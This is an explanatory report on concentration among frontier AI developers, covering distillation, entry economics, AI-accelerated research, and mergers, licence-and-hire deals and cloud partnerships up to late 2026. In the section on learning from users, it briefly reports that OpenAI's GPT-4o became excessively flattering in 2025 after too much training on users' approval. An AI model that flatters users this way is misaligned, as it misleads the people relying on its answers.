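# Corporate consolidation, distillation and the number of independent AI developers

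## The question and the terms it uses

A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of these companies are merging, buying smaller firms, hiring away rivals' teams, or tying themselves through investments and contracts to the businesses that supply their computing power. All of this is usually called consolidation. Developers with less money train cheaper models on the leading models' answers, a practice known as distillation.

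Consolidation lowers the number of independent developers. Distillation lets more companies come close to the best models, but those companies then need the leaders' models to learn from, and their own models may pick up the leaders' mistakes along with their skills. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. But a count like this does not show how many of the 47 are real alternatives to the leaders, or whether one developer, or a very few, could still end up with abilities that nobody else can match.

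### Making and selling a frontier model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces roughly the size of a short word. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous collection of text and code, and adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. This gives the model broad knowledge, but it does not yet behave like a useful assistant. It learns to do so in post-training, when the developer shows it examples of good answers, has people or other models rate its attempts, and rewards it for solving problems with checkable results, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

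Economists often call the product a foundation model, meaning a large model that other businesses can adapt to many uses. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that has one. A model at the frontier one year can be unremarkable the next. A follower is a developer that has no frontier model and narrows the gap with the leaders partly by learning from them.

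Developers offer access to their models in several ways. Members of the public mostly pay for a chat subscription. Businesses tend to pay by the token for an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Such a model is called open-weight. A developer that publishes weights gives up some power over users, because it cannot take back copies they have already downloaded. Subscribers and API customers see only the model's outputs, and the developer can raise their prices or close their accounts.

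In distillation, a developer collects the answers that one model, the teacher, gives to many prompts and trains another model, the student, to answer similarly. The student gains part of the teacher's skill for a fraction of what the teacher cost to build. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones without objection, but disputes arise when the teacher belongs to a competitor.

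### Three meanings of concentration

People who say that AI is "concentrated" may be referring to shares of sales, computing power or top capability. Share of sales, the usual measure in competition policy, is how much of customers' spending each company receives. Share of computing power concerns the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models. The OECD brief cites estimates that in 2023 three companies had 74% of the world market for cloud computing, the renting out of data-centre capacity, and that the chip designer Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work. Share of top capability concerns how many developers have a model at the frontier and how far behind the next developer is.

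The measures gave very different results in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of competing models. All five were open-weight, and they came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. But two American models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, set the standard for capability. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that had just come close to them on important benchmarks (standardised tests of ability), was made by Moonshot AI, which had no model in the top five.

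Token use is also a poor measure of sales. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of the software organisation Mozilla, told Axios that for many routine tasks the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If cheap models handled 80% of all tokens at a fiftieth of the price, the expensive models would still bring in about 93% of the revenue. OpenRouter's data also leave out everyone who subscribes to a chatbot or buys from a developer directly, so its ranking describes price-conscious programmers better than the market as a whole. Because anyone can run an open-weight model, a request to a Chinese model may well run on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre, where it adds to China's share of token use and to America's share of computing power.

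We also can't tell from concentration at one moment whether it will last. The OECD brief puts more weight on whether AI markets stay contestable, meaning that newcomers can still enter and displace the leaders. Its evidence is fairly encouraging. The number of developers on what its economists call the AI Economic Frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a place there typically lasts only a few months. But that frontier consists of the best performance available at each price. It can include a cheap model of middling ability alongside the most capable model, so the eight developers may not all have top capability.

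### What would count as a capability monopoly

A capability monopoly exists when one developer, or a group acting as one, has abilities that no rival can match for long enough to let it set the terms of access. It might decide who may use those abilities and at what price, or what a government must concede to get them. Unlike an ordinary monopoly, a capability monopoly does not depend on sales. A company could sell nine-tenths of all AI services without having one, if several rivals had equally good models. A developer that kept its best model for its own use could have one without selling anything.

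To qualify, an ability has to matter, and rivals must have no substitute for it, whether built, bought or copied. Leading a benchmark for a few months would not be enough. A clearer case would be a model that could find serious flaws in most of the world's widely used software, while no other developer's model could find enough of them for the software's owners to make repairs. If that lasted a year, the developer would in effect choose which banks, hospitals and armies were safe.

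How long a lead needs to be depends on what its holder can do before others catch up, so no fixed number of months is the right threshold. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China remained six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, and Axios took the release as a sign of how quickly any American lead can shrink. That is reasonable for general ability, but good scores on general benchmarks do not show that K3 had closed the gap in the cyber capabilities Amodei described. A developer that uses its own best models to build the next ones faster has what is called an intelligence feedback loop. If the loop is strong enough, a six-month lead could grow even though one would expect followers to erode it.

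"A group acting as one" would include companies under common control and companies that agreed to withhold the same ability from everyone else. It would not include two developers that merely share a minority shareholder, unless that shareholder could direct them both.

### Three tests of pluralism

In this report, pluralism among developers means that several developers are independent in ownership, in essential inputs and in how their models behave. Most of the interesting cases are companies that are independent in some of these ways but not others.

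The ownership test depends on who can tell the company what to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example because different people own and control it. Amazon and Google together owned 28% of it when its shares began trading in November 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*), but their shares carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Anthropic therefore passes the ownership test.

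It is less clear whether the developers are financially independent. The New York Times (2026) reported in September that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had all taken stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of these stakes are small. In March 2026, the technology columnist Siegler put Nvidia's share of Anthropic at 2.6% and Microsoft's at 1.3%. Still, an investor who profits whichever of two rivals wins has less reason to want ruinous competition between them.

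One practical way to apply the test to inputs is to ask what a developer could still build if one supplier refused to deal with it. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Both companies sell their own AI models, which compete with Claude, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may put their own computing needs first. Having more than one supplier reduces this dependence but does not remove it.

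Suppliers can also depend on the developers they supply. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. A supplier that earns this much from a customer has a strong reason not to cut it off. Followers that distil also depend on the teacher model's outputs, and their access to these is much less protected because a leader loses little revenue by closing a follower's account. The leader cannot, however, take back what the student model has already learned.

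The behaviour test puts the same questions to two models and checks whether they make the same errors, refuse the same requests and lean towards the same opinions. If they do, a user who consults both has not really obtained a second opinion, even if the models come from separate companies. Korinek and Vipra (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warned of systemic weaknesses if a single model, or a small set of them, spreads throughout the economy. They had a concentrated market in mind, but many student models trained on one teacher might recreate the same weakness even if different companies sell them.

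The same two economists point to one drawback of pluralism. Competitive pressure can push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a concentrated industry might take better account of the risks of accidents and misuse. This argument concerns how much pluralism to want and does not change how to tell whether it exists.

### The main developers in December 2026

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. The foundation's shares and rights to shares in the company were valued at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that month that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 but lose its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud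 services.

That 27% is out of date. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Once fully paid in, the investment alone would reduce a 27% holding to about 23% if the holder neither bought nor sold shares. SoftBank finished paying its part in October and now owns about 13%, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

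| Developer | Best-known models | Who owns or controls it | Chief backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT, ChatGPT | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft (27% in October 2025, less since), SoftBank (about 13%), Amazon, Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Claude | Its seven co-founders, with a trust that elects most directors | Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%), both without votes |
| Google | Gemini | Alphabet, its parent company | Alphabet's own revenue |
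| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Grok | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company | SpaceX |
| Meta | Llama | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Meta's own revenue |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | A private Chinese company | Investors including Alibaba and Tencent |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, which financed its start |
| Z.ai and MiniMax | GLM; MiniMax | Two separate companies listed in Hong Kong | Public shareholders |
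| Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi | Qwen; Hunyuan; MiMo | Three separate listed technology companies | Each company's own revenue |

The SpaceXAI row reflects two deals, only one of which reduced the number of independent developers. In February 2026, Musk announced that xAI would merge with SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) puts the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX was not building rival frontier models, so the merger gave xAI a richer owner without changing the number of developers. SpaceX then bought Cursor, a fast-growing maker of AI coding tools that also trained models, which removed an independent company. Cursor said in a blog post quoted by Verdict that it wanted access to SpaceX's chips, which would give it "the compute to build stronger models".

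## Why the cost of frontier models favours few developers

Cursor sold itself partly to get access to SpaceX's chips. If frontier models keep getting more expensive to build, other developers will end up in the same position, and the number of independent companies will fall even if nobody intends it. Two economists have worked out this argument in detail and have since changed their minds about part of it.

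### High fixed costs and scarce inputs

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes pretraining as a large cost that a developer must pay before its model has any customers. It cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts the finished model to a particular use, costs much less, and answering a request costs very little. At the time of the paper, OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens that GPT-4o produced, which the paper estimates was close to the company's own cost.

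A developer with a hundred times as many requests as a rival can spread the same training cost over a hundred times as many sales, which is an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because one model can correct prose, find errors in code and give health advice. A developer that has trained a model for one market can enter another for roughly the price of fine-tuning. A newcomer that wants to compete in only one market must either pay to train a foundation model or rent one, possibly from a competitor.

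Computing power, training data and skilled researchers are also scarce. Leading developers increased the computing power used for their largest models about 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. Chips got cheaper over that time, but spending still roughly tripled each year. High-quality public text is running out, and 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, so a late entrant cannot gather what OpenAI gathered before the blocks. Developers can have models generate training text instead, but this takes more computing power, so those short of data need more chips. Skilled researchers prefer to work where the chips and other skilled researchers already are, so newcomers have to pay them extra to move.

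Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, reach a similar conclusion, even though they expect knowledge to spread because patents protect little in this field and engineers change jobs. Large companies can still keep other resources to themselves, such as data centres, the capacity to serve millions of users, and private data. The economists expect newcomers to build applications on a few companies' models, much as developers build apps for smartphones.

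Azoulay and his co-authors saw the best hope for avoiding this in a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away, and they had Meta in mind. In 2026 the most heavily used open-weight models come from Chinese companies instead. But a company that releases its models still controls the computing power that will train the next version, as Azoulay and his co-authors point out, so users can keep an open-weight model but have no say over its successor.

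### How Korinek and Vipra changed their description

Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI as the clear leader in the September 2023 version of *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier, meaning that one company could supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more, and expected intense competition only behind the frontier. In the abstract of an April 2024 draft of the paper, they softened this to a "tendency towards concentration". By November 2024, they described competition at the frontier as fierce.

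GPT-4 had no close rival in 2023. A little over a year later, 16 developers had produced models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. (INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the research as of October 2024, had counted 14.) The first-ranked model had only about a 55% chance of beating the second, and xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

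The count of 16 overstates how crowded the frontier was. The leaderboard's scores imply that the best model of November 2024 would have beaten the original GPT-4 about 71% of the time, so a developer could pass GPT-4 and still be well behind the leader. The narrow gaps between the top models are better evidence for the economists' revised view.

They kept the argument about costs and now compared AI with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies entered, lost money for years and then mostly disappeared. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and they said it was unclear whether investment needs or expected profits would rise faster.

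### How many developers a market can support

A simple model of entry shows why these two growth rates matter so much. Suppose that n developers sell the same service at the same cost per use, c. The price falls in a straight line as they sell more: P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity. Each developer chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. Each then earns, before paying its fixed cost,

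S / (n + 1)², where S = (a − c)² / b.

S is the market's profit scale, which rises when there are more customers or when customers value the service more. If building a model costs F, all n developers can survive only if each earns at least F. That gives the condition

(n + 1)² ≤ S / F.

The table starts with S = 400 and F = 10, then doubles S and triples F every year. All the numbers are illustrative.

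| Year | Profit scale, S | Fixed cost, F | S / F | Developers the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| 1 | 800 | 30 | 26.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 90 | 17.8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 270 | 11.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 810 | 7.9 | 1 |

After two years the market is four times as large but supports three developers instead of five. If F had stayed at 10 while S quadrupled, the market would have supported 11. If both had grown at the same rate, the number would have stayed at five.

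The trend in the table cannot go on indefinitely. By year 6 even a monopolist would earn less than the model costs, so nobody would build it. In practice, F is partly a choice, because each developer decides how large a training run to pay for. When developers expect a bigger market, they are all tempted to spend more in the hope of having the best model, so a growing market does not necessarily make room for more companies.

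Fiercer price competition reduces the number further. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, illustrate this with a factory that can make all the table-tennis balls the world wants. If a rival built a second one, the two owners would undercut each other until the price barely covered the cost of making another ball. Neither would recover what it spent on its factory, so a sensible rival would not build one. In a less extreme case, if hard bargaining halves what each developer in the table earns in competition with its rivals, the market in year 0 supports three developers instead of five.

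Korinek and Vipra thought that AI developers in 2024 were close to this kind of price war. If so, low prices were good for customers at the time but also a reason to expect some developers to leave the market. The effect is softened because a developer that is short of chips cannot serve all of a rival's customers, and because customers may not regard the products as identical.

### What the inputs cost in 2025 and 2026

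According to Goldstein and Salib, GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and some observers estimate that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. Korinek and Vipra note that such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs developers use to find a design that works.

The money that developers raise gives a better idea of their total costs. OpenAI's $110 billion round in February 2026 was about a hundred times the higher estimate for GPT-5. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Some of this money pays for chips to serve customers, an expense that grows with sales, so not all of it is a fixed cost in the sense of the model above.

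Spending on infrastructure has grown to match. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure of $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That is about $410 billion a year, or 0.4% of world output, though it covers all cloud computing. By late 2026 one developer, Anthropic, had committed to spend at least $231 billion with Google and Amazon over the next decade.

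A single AI answer costs little, but the total cost of running a model can be large. Azoulay and his co-authors mention an informal estimate that running ChatGPT cost more every week than training GPT-4 had cost in total. If running costs are that large, training costs matter less, and so do the savings from spreading them over more customers. But a newcomer then needs enormous computing capacity to serve its users as well as a good model, and a few cloud companies own most of that capacity.

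### Learning from users

High fixed costs limit the number of developers, but which ones survive and whether the leader's advantage grows depend more on feedback loops. In a data feedback loop, users' conversations with a popular model provide training data that improves the model, which then attracts more users.

Korinek and Vipra think this loop is real but weaker than it was for digital platforms, because conversations with users are not the main source of improvement in language models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such a loop can favour the company that is behind if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. If, for illustration, quality rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, a follower that goes from 10 units of data to 20 improves as much as a leader that goes from 100 to 200. To keep its lead, the leader has to collect ten times as much new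 data, which requires roughly ten times as many users.

Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that most progress since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires a large supply of well-designed problems and simulated workplaces, which a developer's engineers can build without any users. Too much training on users' approval can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. For now, the data loop looks like a modest advantage.

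### Using AI to build better AI

The intelligence feedback loop, in which a developer's best models help build its next ones, could be much stronger. According to Korinek and Vipra, the loop separates the leader from the rest only if further progress does not become harder too quickly. The leader must also have help its rivals lack. If it sells its best model to everyone, rival engineers can use that model too, so the loop favours a developer most while its best model is unreleased.

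In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. This is a large change in who does the research, but the estimate does not measure how much faster the research goes.

Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to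 keep up its old pace.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's models predict text at the end of pretraining. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that come next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) for METR, which evaluates AI models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year.

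Either an intelligence feedback loop or ordinary catching up could produce a bend like this. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, solving the problem around March 2026 let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use computing power it had not yet exploited, so the steep part of the curve is temporary. The dates fit this explanation, but there are too few models after the bend to tell which explanation is right.

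Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply to Pachocki and pointed out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning. Two broader capability indices did not show the same break in trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR has hypothesised that models differ in how much they gain from longer answers.

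Even if OpenAI's use of its own models did speed up its research, that would not be enough to create a capability monopoly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use their own models in research, and if all three speed up equally, none gains a lead over the others. Less advanced developers would be at a disadvantage, because they would be doing the same work with weaker models or with whatever the leaders chose to sell them.

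### RAND's leader-follower model

In a RAND study, Sytsma examines when an early lead in AI fades and when it reinforces itself. The study concerns two economic blocs, such as rival countries, and assumes that AI can completely replace human labour, but its mathematics helps show what must be true for the feedback argument to hold.

The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower: in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. Leaving aside the leader's temporary head start, the quality gap x and the use gap z change as follows when hardware is plentiful:

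- rate of change of x = λₓx + βz
- rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

λₓ is the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks by itself. If it is negative, the follower catches up through imitation and the spread of knowledge. At −0.14, half the gap disappears in five years. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve faster, which is the intelligence feedback loop. β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens use. λ_z measures how fast the gap in use closes by itself, and is always negative in the study.

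A lead can grow even without an intelligence feedback loop. If λₓ and λ_z are both negative, the gaps still widen whenever βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. For example, if both are −0.2, either gap would halve in about three and a half years without the effect of the other, but the lead grows if β and ρ are each above 0.2. When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over, in which the leader spends its higher income on more chips, which lead to wider use and better technology.

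Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn randomly from wide ranges. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start widened the gap but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λₓ.

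These percentages depend on the range of λₓ sampled and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence feedback loop from the start. Comparing the runs with and without one is more informative. Of the roughly 2,500 runs expected to start with a loop, 1,942 (about three-quarters) reached the hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about one in twenty) did.

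The follower's chances of recovery also depended on the intelligence feedback loop. Sytsma tested cases where the follower took strong measures to slow the leader's technology and hardware once the leader's income was five times its own. In runs that would otherwise have ended in a hundredfold gap, these measures prevented it 93% of the time without the loop and 12% with it.

Companies differ from blocs in ways that could raise or lower λₓ. They can hire one another's staff, buy from the same chip suppliers and learn from one another's models, all of which should make λₓ more negative. But they can also raise money from investors worldwide in a few weeks, so a company that pulls ahead can expand faster than a country could. For companies as for blocs, the most important question is whether λₓ is positive, and we cannot yet tell from the 2026 evidence.

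### The case against natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib think the whole argument for concentration is out of date. They argue that the earlier literature, including RAND's 2024 assessment of natural-monopoly conditions and an article by Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland on competition between foundation models, came before two decisive changes: the move to reinforcement learning and the arrival of cheap open-weight models from DeepSeek.

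OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and may have spent about $5 billion running its models. That would leave about $8 billion to cover the $1 billion fixed cost of a training run. In the entry model, if four equal developers each earned eight times their fixed cost, the market would have room for 13 developers.

This result depends heavily on what counts as a fixed cost. If research, trial runs and salaries brought the total to $8 billion, there could be at most four developers. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies lose a great deal of money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. But when a model is out of date within months, a developer has to repeat much of that investment for the next one. The investment is then part of the fixed cost of staying at the frontier, and $1 billion is far too low an estimate.

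Their second, stronger argument is that a company can compete without matching the leader's spending, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. They cite an estimate that it halves every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips falls behind by much less than a factor of ten. They say railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen as fast.

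Falling costs explain only part of the followers' success. At that rate, a developer that waits six months still pays about 59% of the original price. DeepSeek released its V3 model about 21 months after GPT-4, when the trend would have cut a $100 million training bill to roughly $16 million. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on training V3, which was a much better model than GPT-4. The $5 million excludes earlier research, so the comparison makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it was. Clever engineering and learning from the leaders' models may each explain some of the remaining difference.

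Goldstein and Salib also point out that customers do not treat the products as identical. Some prefer Claude's manner or its code, others think ChatGPT is better at mathematics, and many will pay for both. When products differ, a price cut by one developer takes fewer customers from the others, and the table-tennis example no longer applies.

They are less convincing about how the survivors would pay for new models. In one of their scenarios for 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, charge little more than their running costs and make a profit of about 1%, or $100 billion. OpenAI raised more than that in a single round in 2026. If the cost of a frontier model keeps rising anywhere near as fast as it has, that profit could not pay for one, and some of the four would have to merge or stop developing frontier models.

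The disagreement matters most for abilities that only the newest models have. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for anything its latest model can do that no open-weight model can. They regard this as a healthy reward for innovation, since followers usually end the monopoly within months. But if AI research sped up threefold, a follower six months behind would be as far from the frontier as one 18 months behind at the old pace.

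## Mergers, hiring deals and cloud partnerships

High fixed costs give developers a reason to combine, but none of the large deals since 2024 joined two frontier developers. Buyers mostly targeted start-ups that might have reached the frontier, or suppliers and customers of frontier developers. Competition authorities have struggled with several of these deals because they were not legally mergers.

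### SpaceX's two purchases

xAI was in a weak position when it merged with SpaceX in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue, much of which came from Elon Musk's other businesses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026), Musk wanted to build a "vertically-integrated innovation engine". Vertical integration means that one company owns successive stages of production, here the data centres, the models and the services that people buy. Musk already controlled both companies, so the merger did not even change who decides what becomes of Grok.

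Before SpaceX bought it, Cursor was independent of the competing AI developers. Its editor let programmers write code with whichever company's model they liked, and Ehsan (2026) writes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers chose it partly for this neutrality. Cursor also trained its own coding models. In April 2026, SpaceX said it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion to "work together" with it (WTOP, 2026). SpaceX chose to buy and completed the purchase on 14 August. According to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), SpaceX's AI business had won few corporate customers until then, and Cursor already had a large following among professional programmers.

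SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build at the start of December. The company's coding tools still run models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026). But SpaceX has its own model to sell, and it now decides which models the editor offers and which one it suggests first.

### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to license a start-up's technology and offers jobs to the start-up's founders and best engineers. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can still license the same technology to others. Most of the fee goes to the start-up's investors. The start-up keeps its name and legal independence but loses many of the people who could have built its next product.

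In March 2024, Microsoft paid Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, about $650 million and hired two of its three co-founders and most of its staff. Less than two weeks earlier, Inflection had announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Amazon made a similar deal in June, hiring the chief executive and other co-founders of Adept, which was building models that operate ordinary software for users. In August, Google rehired two former researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, from their chatbot company Character.AI in a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion. All three start-ups had trained their own large models, but none was a serious contender to build frontier models afterwards.

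The deals of 2025 involved companies further from frontier model development. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale prepared training data for many developers, including Meta's rivals Google and OpenAI, which cut back their work with it after the deal. In July, Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology and hire leaders from Windsurf, a coding company that competed with Cursor. OpenAI had earlier tried to buy Windsurf outright. Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf a few days after Google's deal.

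Nvidia then made the same kind of deal with chip designers. In September 2025 it spent more than $900 million to hire the chief executive and other staff of the chip start-up Enfabrica and to license its technology (Shibu 2025, *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia*). Three months later it made a deal with Groq, which designs chips for running finished models and is unrelated to Musk's Grok. Shortly before the deal, Groq had about 485 employees and a valuation of $6.9 billion (California Insider, *Nvidia Strikes Tech-and-Talent Deal With AI Startup Groq*). Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts the price at $17 billion, while other reports say $20 billion. Either price is high for a non-exclusive licence, which Groq can still sell to others.

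In August 2026, Nvidia again made a deal with a start-up that builds models, Poolside. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* reports that Nvidia paid $6 billion for the software Poolside used to build its models, offered jobs to 109 of its staff and invested another $1 billion in the remaining company. Poolside told investors in a letter that the deal "is not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (a purchase made to get the staff). The three founders are staying, while the engineers who leave will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open-weight models.

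### Which companies the deals removed

| Deal | Approximate price | What the target was | What stayed separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | $650 million | Would-be entrant | A smaller company selling to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept, 2024 | Not published | Would-be entrant | A much smaller company |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | $2.7 billion | Would-be entrant | The chatbot service |
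| Meta and Scale AI, 2025 | $14.3 billion | Supplier of training data | The company, with Meta owning 49% |
| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | $2.4 billion | Customer of frontier developers | The product, which Cognition bought |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, 2025 | $900 million | Supplier of chips | The company, without its chief executive |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | $17–20 billion | Supplier of chips | A cloud service |
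| SpaceX and xAI, 2026 | Part of a $1.25 trillion merger | Frontier developer or close to it | Nothing, but SpaceX had no rival model |
| SpaceX and Cursor, 2026 | $60 billion | Customer, and would-be entrant | Nothing |
| Nvidia and Poolside, 2026 | $7 billion | Would-be entrant | The founders and a smaller company |

None of these ten deals reduced the number of frontier developers. Five involved a supplier or a customer, if Cursor counts as a customer, and four involved a would-be entrant. Buyers spent about $95 billion on suppliers and customers, including $60 billion on Cursor, and a little over $10 billion on would-be entrants, excluding Adept. Smaller hiring deals rarely make the news, so the table probably misses more would-be entrants than suppliers.

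Vertical deals therefore dominate. They leave the number of frontier developers unchanged but give newcomers fewer neutral companies to buy from and sell through. The loss of would-be entrants is harder to judge, because most start-ups that set out to build a frontier model would have failed anyway. Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Poolside might all have dropped out without a buyer. But the buyers removed the chance that one of them would become a major independent developer, as Anthropic did after being a start-up with no product in 2021.

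### Cloud partnerships

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also formed partnerships with developers without hiring their staff. In a typical partnership, the cloud company invests in a developer, which agrees to spend much of the money on using the investor's data centres. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The study drew on documents that the FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over.

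The FTC's staff found that, besides a financial return, the cloud companies had received, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted on decisions, some exclusivity, and access to confidential technical and business information. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they warned that such partnerships could make chips and engineers scarcer for other developers and make it expensive for the developers in them to change cloud provider.

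Some of these ties have loosened since. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI for a right to match other suppliers' offers of new capacity. It gave up that right in October, while OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft has also become less dependent on OpenAI. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) records that Microsoft began offering Claude in one of its products in September 2025, invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and by March 2026 let customers choose Claude within Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work.

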